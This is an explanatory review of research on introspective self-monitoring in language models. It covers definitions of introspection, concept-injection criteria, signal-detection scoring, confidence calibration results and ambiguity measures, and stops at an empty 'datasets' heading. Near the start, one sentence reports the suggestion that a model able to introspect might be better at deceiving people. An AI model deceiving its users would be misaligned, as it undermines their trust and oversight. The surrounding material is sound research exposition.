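# Introspective monitoring in language models: tracking uncertainty, detecting ambiguity and recognising injected concepts

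## What self-monitoring means and what a test of it must rule out

In research on language models, introspective monitoring means that a model registers and reports facts about its own current internal state. A model might track how uncertain it is of an answer, notice that a question has two readings, or recognise a concept that an experimenter has added to its internal processing and distinguish it from the words of the prompt. Introspective monitoring is part of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own cognitive processes, which psychologists had studied in people for decades before computer scientists adopted the term. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no shared definition. Some researchers use the term for any model that revises its own output, and others use it for a model's judgement of what it knows.

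Interest in self-monitoring is partly practical. If a model could report reliably on its own state, users could ask it whether it was guessing, and developers could check some of its claims without building a separate tool. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, notes that such a model might also be better at deceiving people. These possibilities do not depend on whether models are conscious, which the experiments do not address.

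### The parts of a language model that the tests touch

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to this vector rather than overwrite it, what an experimenter adds at one layer remains, in some form, for later layers to act on.

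Attention heads, which sit inside the layers, move information between positions. A head working at the current token gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from those with the largest weights. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score $\ell_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and then into next-word probabilities:

$$p_i \propto \exp(\ell_i / T)$$

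$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At a low temperature the system nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

The model caches its internal states for earlier tokens, and its attention heads read those states instead of recomputing them. Its reports can therefore draw on what it computed several sentences earlier without relying on the visible words.

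Developers train a model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model that only continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and talks about itself in a particular way. Either stage can teach a model what to say when someone asks about its inner life.

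Three research tools recur in the experiments. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations; its success shows that the information is present, though the model may make no use of it. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept: Lindsey obtained one for "all caps" by taking the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracting those for a control prompt. The logit lens takes the vector $v$ from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it early,

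$$\text{scores} = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(v),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the word scores, to show what the model would say from there. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used it to follow how far the open model Qwen3-32B leaned towards one or the other side of an ethical dilemma from layer to layer.

### Why asking the model does not settle the matter

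The obvious way to test self-monitoring is to ask a model about its own processing. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed that it had read the poem aloud several times while revising, which it cannot do. Other parts of the list could be more accurate, since "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely describe activations that represent those characteristics, but Comșa and Shanahan consider mimicry far more likely. The training text contains many people's descriptions of how they write, and a model that has learned to continue such text can produce a similar description whether or not it matches anything happening inside the model.

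More careful questioning does not help much, because it only produces more text from the same source, and a true report can use the same words as an invented one. For the same reason, the nonsense about reading aloud does not show that every self-report is invented.

People have a version of this problem too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers raised it directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why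 they had said Tide, students answered that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position rely on a theory about what usually makes someone choose stockings or think of a detergent, rather than a memory of how they decided, even though it feels like looking inward.

The evidence for that reading came from observers who had only read a description of an experiment. They predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, including the mistaken ones. The participants' reports can therefore be explained without assuming that they had access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson proposed to speak of awareness only when a person's report is more accurate than that of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

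Their pessimism about people is open to question. They conceded that some shoppers, to avoid looking foolish, may have denied that position affected their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the paper's legacy mixed because it was very widely cited but no experimental programme continued it. A more recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared the weight people said they gave to each attribute of an option with the weights that best fitted their actual choices, and found average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 across its experiments. So people know a good deal about some of their decisions. The requirement that self-reports be more accurate than an outside observer's account has held up better, and it applies to machines with little change.

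### How much an outsider could have worked out

Comșa and Shanahan do not make that demand. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the state to the report. The elephant poem fails because it has no plausible link of this kind. Their successful example concerns temperature, which the user's software sets for each conversation. Gemini Pro 1.0 cannot look up its own temperature, but the setting affects its prose, which stays in the context where the model can read it. In one run at a low temperature, the model judged the setting "relatively low" because its answers had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection even though the causal process included visible text. Their definition matches one family of philosophical accounts, which hold that people learn about their own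 minds with the same methods they use to learn about other people's, though Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether those accounts are right about people.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows the sleeper the reading on waking, and the sleeper correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the thin definition counts this as introspection, although anybody in the room could have done the same. Song and colleagues would reserve the word for a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge of the situation could get it with the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of what philosophers call privileged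 access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the everyday example of hunger, which you know you feel without having to watch your own behaviour.

The definition needs its reference to cost because an outsider with a copy of a model's weights could recompute every activation in an undisturbed run, where the activations follow entirely from the weights and the text so far. For a language model, privileged access therefore has to mean something like knowledge that the model gets with little computation and that others, who have only the prompt and the output, do not, rather than knowledge that nobody else could obtain by any means. Whether a model has privileged access also depends on what the third party is allowed to do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses models with artificially trained preferences, which an observer of a single conversation could not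 guess but an observer free to sample many of the models' choices could estimate.

Song and colleagues tried the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence. Each model then judged the temperature of its own sentences and those of the other models, with the prompt and the sentence in view. Accuracy was no better than chance in either case, and the models had no advantage in judging their own sentences. The experiment is small and covers only one setting, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or better models may do more. Still, it shows that a correct answer about temperature is weak evidence of self-monitoring unless we also compare how well the model judges its own sentences and those of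 other models.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey, like Song and colleagues, rejects the thin definition, and his own account has four requirements. The first is that the model's description of its state must be accurate. Models fail this requirement when they claim knowledge they lack or misdescribe how they carry out a calculation.

The description must also be grounded, meaning that it would have changed accordingly if the state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is right, but it can say this simply because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its architecture.

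A self-report must also meet the criterion of internality, which means that the state must not influence the report through the model's own earlier output. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model's activations towards some concept until the model writes about little else. After a few sentences, the model may correctly report that it is fixated on the concept, but it could have inferred this from its own text, as any reader could. The temperature reports in Comșa and Shanahan fail this criterion for the same reason.

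Lindsey's last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define, and he explains it with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". This sentence is accurate and grounded, and it does not rely on the model's earlier output. But the model had registered nothing about itself until the word "love" appeared. Lindsey requires that the model represent the state internally, as "a thought about love", before or while it speaks.

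He does not claim to have shown such representations directly. He uses questions that a model cannot answer just by having an urge to say a certain word. When a model is asked whether it notices an injected thought, an urge to say "love" is not enough to produce a "yes". The model needs some further step, such as registering that the concept does not fit the context. Claude Opus 4.1 both answered "yes" and identified the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and that result prompted much of the current debate.

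Which studies are relevant depends partly on how introspection is defined. Lindsey prefers to reserve "introspection" for a model's access to its current states, and to use "self-modelling" for knowledge of the form "if someone asked me this, I would answer that", which a model could have without inspecting anything at the time.

### Being altered and representing that one was altered

Singh and colleagues doubt that the further step amounts to metacognition. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, by which they mean that the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The other is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

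They add this condition because a language model uses its activations for everything it does. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it relies on its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on its sentiment representations. They explain the difference with an idea from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. To meet the condition, a model must do something of the reflective kind.

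Accuracy alone does not show that a system monitors itself. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (length) of an activation vector passes a threshold. If injections tend to lengthen the vector, the rule will detect them reliably. It has privileged access, since the prompt does not reveal the norm. Its output is accurate and grounded, and does not depend on earlier text. Yet it seems odd to say that the rule monitors anything as a state of itself. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless a larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

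This standard is demanding, and its proponents admit that they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation of another. They do say what would count as evidence. A genuine representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality, and other processes in the model should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from its usual trigger, by raising the norm without an injection and by injecting without raising the norm. Even the proponents' own experiment, which compares injected concepts with concepts introduced through the prompt, tests something weaker than second-order computation.

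The norm rule might be good enough for someone who only wants a tamper alarm. But if something other than tampering raises the norm, the alarm will still report altered activations with the same confidence. It therefore matters in practice which mechanism produced a report, however one defines "introspection".

### Scoring the reports

A count of correct detections can mislead badly, since a model can score well by saying yes to everything. Experimenters therefore mix trials in which they inject a concept with control trials in which they do not. The hit rate $H$ is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of control trials on which it reports one anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, combines the two:

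$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The formula is based on the idea that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies around one average on trials with an injection and around another on trials without. The model answers yes when the evidence passes its threshold. A higher threshold lowers both $H$ and $F$ but does not change $d'$, the distance between the two averages.

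Take a model that reports an injection on 60% of injection trials and 20% of control trials:

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.20) \approx 0.253 - (-0.842) \approx 1.10$$

A model that always says yes has $H = F = 1$. Strictly, $z(1)$ is infinite, so analysts commonly move rates of 0 and 1 inwards by half a trial. With equally many trials of each kind the two terms then cancel, and the model scores 0. Some researchers report the plain difference $H - F$ instead, and Lindsey's summary score is of this type, with only correctly named concepts counting as hits. The two measures can disagree, as four imaginary models with 100 trials of each kind show:

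| Model | $H$ | $F$ | $H - F$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Says yes on every trial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Says yes on 60% of trials, whatever happens | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarely says yes, never wrongly | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.73 |

The worked example scores higher than the cautious model on the plain difference but lower on $d'$. The cautious model's $d'$ of 1.73 also depends on the half-trial correction, and would rise to about 2.45 with 1,000 trials of each kind and the same rates. When false alarms are close to zero, it is safer to look at $H$ and $F$ themselves.

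Many reports are graded, such as a stated confidence from 0 to 100. For these, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If a model gives 90 and 80 to two right answers, and 85 and 60 to two wrong ones, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 1.10 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78.

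AUROC measures only how confidence ranks right answers against wrong ones. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its confidence figures would still mislead anyone who took them at face value. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) from calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right).

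In injection experiments, $d'$ and AUROC correct for a model's general tendency to say yes, which raises $H$ and $F$ alike, but not for a yes-bias caused by the injection. An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. This would raise $H$ but not $F$, because control trials have no injection, and the score would look like detection. To catch this bias, experimenters have to repeat the injection and ask the model unrelated questions whose correct answer is clearly no.

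## Confidence tests: whether models know when they are right

A model's uncertainty about its own answer is the easiest of its internal states to test. Researchers ask questions with known answers, grade the model's replies, and check whether it was more confident when it was right. The test doesn't require access to activations, so researchers can also run it on commercial models. However, confidence can track correctness for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring.

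### Ways to obtain a confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token such as "B", so the next-token probabilities include one for each option. If the model puts 0.7 on B and 0.1 on each of three others, its confidence in B is 0.7. Some researchers use the entropy of these probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Written answers are harder to score this way, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

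An experimenter can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Xiong and colleagues told models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. This works on any model that produces text, including those whose developers do not release probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, so it may only be imitating how people express confidence.

In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the model first answers a question. The experimenter then shows it the question with the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability the model assigns to "(A)", called P(True). This measure applies to the claim as a whole, so it depends less on how the answer is worded. However, the model has no explicit way of knowing that the proposed answer is its own,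 so P(True) is closer to a judgement of the answer than to a memory of having produced it.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model, which learned to give the probability of "I know", or P(IK), at the last token of the question.

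Repeated sampling yields a confidence without any question about the model itself. The experimenter puts the same question to the model $M$ times and counts how many of the sampled answers $\hat{Y}_i$ match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

Exact matching breaks down once answers are sentences, because "Washington" and "It was George Washington" would count as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar dealt with this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), where they introduced semantic entropy. A separate language model sorts the samples into clusters and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The probability of a cluster $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers $s$ in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

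$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If a developer withholds the probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can be used to estimate $p(c \mid x)$. Suppose that eight of ten samples name Washington, in four wordings that occur twice each, and the other two name Jefferson in identical words. The entropy over wordings is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, the maximum for five wordings, but the semantic entropy is about 0.50. A low semantic entropy shows that the model keeps giving the same answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time scores 0.

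Finally, researchers can infer confidence from a model's behaviour by letting it skip a question, withdraw an answer, or hand the question to a teammate. Psychologists developed tests of this kind for animals, which cannot say how confident they are. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted them to language models, whose self-reports he does not trust.

### Calibration and sensitivity

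A model can do well on calibration and badly on sensitivity, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states 70% confidence every time, which matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B states 95% on its seven right answers and 80% on its three wrong ones. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the model's average confidence is 90.5%, which makes it overconfident by about 20 points.

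Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence and take the gap in each group between the mean confidence $m_b$ and the share of right answers $a_b$. They then average the gaps, with weights for the number of answers $n_b$ in each group. The Brier score mixes calibration with sensitivity by averaging the squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

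$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - m_b|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% on everything | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B: 95% when right, 80% when wrong | 90.5% | 0.275 | 1 | 0.19 |

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. Model B is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check, and its confidence figures are easy to correct, since a user who has seen enough of them can learn to read "80%" as "probably wrong". No similar correction would help with Model A. Sensitivity is also better evidence of self-monitoring than calibration is. To be well calibrated, Model A needs only to state its average score, which it could do without registering anything about the particular answer.

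AUROC has a weakness too, because it tends to rise with accuracy even when self-monitoring stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two options using noisy internal evidence. It picks the option the evidence favours, and is more confident when the evidence is stronger. If its $d'$ on the task is 1, it gets 69% of questions right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. On easier questions, with a $d'$ of 2, it gets 84% right and the AUROC rises to 0.80, even though the rule that turns evidence into confidence has not changed. Right answers on the easier questions rest on stronger evidence and errors on weaker evidence, so confidence separates them better.

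Psychologists correct for this with a quantity called meta-$d'$. They take the confidence ratings that a person or model actually gave to right and wrong answers, and work out what $d'$ an ideal observer, who used all the evidence behind the answers, would need in order to produce ratings that separate the two equally well. Dividing by the real $d'$ gives a measure of efficiency:

$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

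The imaginary model scores 1 on both sets of questions. A model with a $d'$ of 2 whose confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 would score 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence draws on information that did not go into the answer. Liu and colleagues note that such methods usually need a fixed set of response options or an external judgement of correctness, which makes them awkward for open-ended questions. Many studies of language models report only AUROC, so comparisons between models of different accuracy need care.

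### The early results

The first large models were poorly calibrated. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got a much better result from base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing listed answers is evidently easier for a model than judging whether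 any of them is right.

P(True) is the harder test. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models' estimates stayed near 50% and were poorly calibrated. The estimates improved when the prompt contained 20 examples, and on short-answer tasks they improved further when the model saw five of its own samples before judging one of them. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were then right far more often than its answers in general. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers.

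The predictions made before answering transferred only partly to new tasks. After training on trivia questions alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.624 on school-level maths word problems and 0.606 on passage completion. Training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and passage completion raised the AUROC on the word problems to 0.752, even though they were still not in the training data. P(IK) also depended on the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18%, and it rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall was placed before the question.

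These were mostly base models, whereas the public uses assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. The models' probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

Xiong and colleagues tested how well five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, could state their confidence in answers to tasks ranging from arithmetic to professional law. On one set of mathematics problems, the models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was far lower. To improve the estimates, they had models reason before answering, rate their answers in a fresh conversation, or list several guesses with a probability for each. They also tested whether models kept their answers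 after a misleading hint. Some of these methods reduced overconfidence, but none was consistently the best. Methods that used the models' internal probabilities did somewhat better, though Xiong and colleagues describe the gap as narrow, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC". Both figures are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the problem was probably not only in how the models put their confidence into words.

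### Stated confidence in 2026

Results have improved since, though unevenly. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being prompted to reason first. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. High capability evidently does not guarantee informative confidence ratings, since among the newest models at the time, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.792 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 0.649.

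Cacioli sorted the questions into six domains and averaged the results across models. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, with a mean AUROC of 0.750, and least informative on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Factual recall, social and moral subjects, and the humanities fell between, at 0.69 to 0.70. This order does not simply follow difficulty, because accuracy was lowest on the applied questions. Cacioli suggests that models may have a clearer internal signal of whether they have retrieved a specific fact than of whether a chain of plausible steps has gone wrong, but he did not examine their internal states. The averages are much more reliable than any single model's profile. When he split the questions randomly in half, a model's pattern across the six domains in one half barely predicted its pattern in the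 other (a median correlation of 0.16), partly because strong models make so few mistakes that a domain score may depend on a handful of them.

A higher AUROC in a newer model doesn't necessarily mean better self-monitoring. Google's Gemma models went from 0.565 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.771 (Gemma 4 31B), and Claude Opus from 0.708 (version 4.1) to 0.798 (version 4.5). Cacioli examined the questions that the older model in each pair had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. The newer Gemma model had mostly stopped making these confident mistakes, getting 83% of the questions right, but it was barely less confident than its predecessor on the ones it still got wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81, which looks much more like an improvement in monitoring.

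The study's first version reported an AUROC of 0.530 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, which suggested that the model had almost no insight into its errors. The study was later corrected because the analysis software had inserted a confidence of 50 wherever it found no number in the reply, which happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions. On the 518 usable replies the AUROC is 0.800, though these are not a random sample of the questions.

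It is unclear whether extended reasoning helps models judge their own answers. Liu and colleagues summarise two studies that found no benefit. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning traces improved performance but made self-assessment less accurate, and Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predict their own success better than chance but that reasoning models do so no better than others. Cacioli reported a higher AUROC for the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B (0.745) than for the ordinary version (0.637), but AUROC does not separate better monitoring from better answers. Reasoning also makes answer probabilities less useful as a measure of confidence. Ackerman observed that models in reasoning mode put nearly all their probability on one option by the time they answered, which leaves little variation to analyse.

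Confidence may not be the best thing to ask models about. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort, ability and the pleasantness of the task. Effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) among commercial models and 8.4 among open ones. Choosing the best scale for each model after seeing the results inflates these gaps somewhat, but effort came out best often enough that selection is unlikely to explain them entirely. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, whereas confidence and ability did better on recall tasks. Pleasantness and the other emotional scales were of little use.

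### Whether models act on their confidence

If a model's stated confidence reflects a signal the model can use, that signal should also guide its choices. In a separate set of 524 questions, Cacioli had asked 20 of the 33 models after each answer whether they wanted to keep or withdraw it. Across these models, how well the decisions separated right answers from wrong ones was uncorrelated with how well stated confidence did so on MMLU (rank correlation 0.00). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers but had a respectable AUROC of 0.769 on MMLU. The tests differed in both questions and format, so the mismatch does not prove that the two ways of asking tap different signals. It does mean that failing one test is poor evidence that a model has no usable confidence.

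Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models skip hard questions and measured their accuracy on the rest. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything and 32.2% when it could skip. Asking it to consider its confidence first raised this to 35.2%, and asking about the effort required raised it to 39.4%. Gemini 3.0 Flash stayed between 52% and 53% under every instruction because it rarely skipped the questions it would have got wrong. Its ratings before answering were still informative, so it had a usable signal but made little use of it when choosing which questions to skip.

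Ackerman's Delegate Game tests confidence without asking the model to report it. The model first sees a teammate's record on similar questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman had identified in an earlier test. He used two sets of questions, one on scientific reasoning and one on obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

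Many models delegated more on questions they had previously failed, but the effect was weak. Ackerman measured it with a partial correlation, which shows how closely two things vary together when other factors are held constant. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. This understates how much a model uses its internal signal of confidence, since that signal may itself be a poor guide to correctness. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. More recent models generally did better.

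Some of the shortfall has little to do with monitoring. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, were reluctant to delegate, perhaps because post-training had taught them to answer every question. The models also changed their earlier answers to nearly 30% of the questions they did not delegate, so their uncertainty during the game may have differed from what Ackerman had measured. The practical benefit of delegating was small. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team outscored its better player working alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

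Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would answer. The experimenter tells the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. The model must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because any change of prompt sometimes makes models switch answers, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version, in which the earlier reply had been "lost in transmission". Several models switched more often than in the neutral version, but at best about half as often as they should have. He then checked whether other strategies could explain the switching. A model that guessed at random would do no better than chance on questions it had got wrong before, and one that picked implausible options would rarely choose its original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks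 on both multiple-choice sets. These are not the models with the most informative stated confidence, though the analysis did not include OpenAI's newer models.

### Confidence from the look of the question

A model can have well-calibrated and fairly sensitive confidence without monitoring its own processing. Suppose it recognises two kinds of question and has learned from similar text that it gets 90% of one kind right and 40% of the other, so it states those percentages as its confidence. With equal numbers of both kinds, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is about 0.77, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on MMLU. But its stated confidence depends only on how the question looks, and would be the same if the model's processing of that particular question had gone wrong.

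Cacioli's results rule out the simplest version of this. If a model's confidence depended only on which of the six domains a question belonged to, the model would score 0.5 within each domain, whereas the averages lie between 0.66 and 0.75. But its confidence could still depend on other cues, such as the question's length or style, or an obscure name in it.

Ackerman tried to remove such cues statistically. He controlled for topic, question length, the share of unusual characters and, in the reasoning set, human ratings of difficulty. For models that release their probabilities, he also asked how many college-educated people would know the answer, and controlled for that. He reports the correlations that remained after these controls. The surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and models sometimes used them badly. For example, several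 delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly found that effort ratings still predicted errors after they controlled for text length and outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which would not happen if they were judging the task alone. These controls cover only the cues that the researchers measured.

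Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training text. Both learned to predict their own success on trivia questions, and the researchers compared these predictions, called P(IK), on questions that only one of the models could answer. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have been less confident on the same questions. The gap of about six points shows that the predictions depend slightly on which model makes them. This effect need not come from a model inspecting its current state, because training had shown each model many examples of the kind of question it gets right.

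## Ambiguity tests: whether models notice that a question has several readings

A model can be unsure of an answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question could mean more than one thing. Confidence tests mostly use questions with a single right answer, so they reveal little about the second case. A model that lacks the knowledge should hedge or look the answer up, while one facing an ambiguous question should ask what the user means.

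### Ignorance and ambiguity

Suppose a user asks "When did he win the cup?" and a model gives 1998 and 2002 a probability of 50% each. The model may not have learned the year, even though the conversation makes it clear which player and which cup the user means. Or it may have learned that one player won in 1998 and another in 2002, but be unable to determine which of them "he" is. The entropy of the answers is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in both cases. The difference appears only after the user clarifies the question, when the model settles on one year in the second case but stays split in the first.

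Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain however much the model learned aleatoric. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, used the effect of clarification to separate them. For a question $X$, an answer $Y$ and a clarification $C$,

$$H(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big] + I(Y; C \mid X).$$

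The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once a clarification has fixed the reading. The second is the mutual information between reading and answer, which measures how far the answer depends on the reading. With two equally likely clarifications, the same total can split in different ways:

| Cause | Answers under clarification A | Answers under clarification B | Total | Remaining | Mutual information |
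|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 1998 or 2002, 50% each | 1998 or 2002, 50% each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 1998 | 2002 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Some of both | 1998 (90%), 2002 (10%) | 1998 (10%), 2002 (90%) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Hou and colleagues treat the mutual information as an estimate of ambiguity. They are more cautious about attributing the remaining uncertainty to the model's ignorance. That attribution is correct only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. For example, "Name a city in France" is clear, but a well-informed model will still spread its answers over many cities.

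The total in the formula is the entropy of the answers pooled over all the clarified versions, which can differ from the entropy of the model's answers to the original question. A model that always assumes the question is about the first player will answer "1998" every time, with an entropy of 0, even though the pooled answers are evenly split. In that case, measures that only resample answers to the original question, such as semantic entropy, don't detect the ambiguity.

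### The datasets

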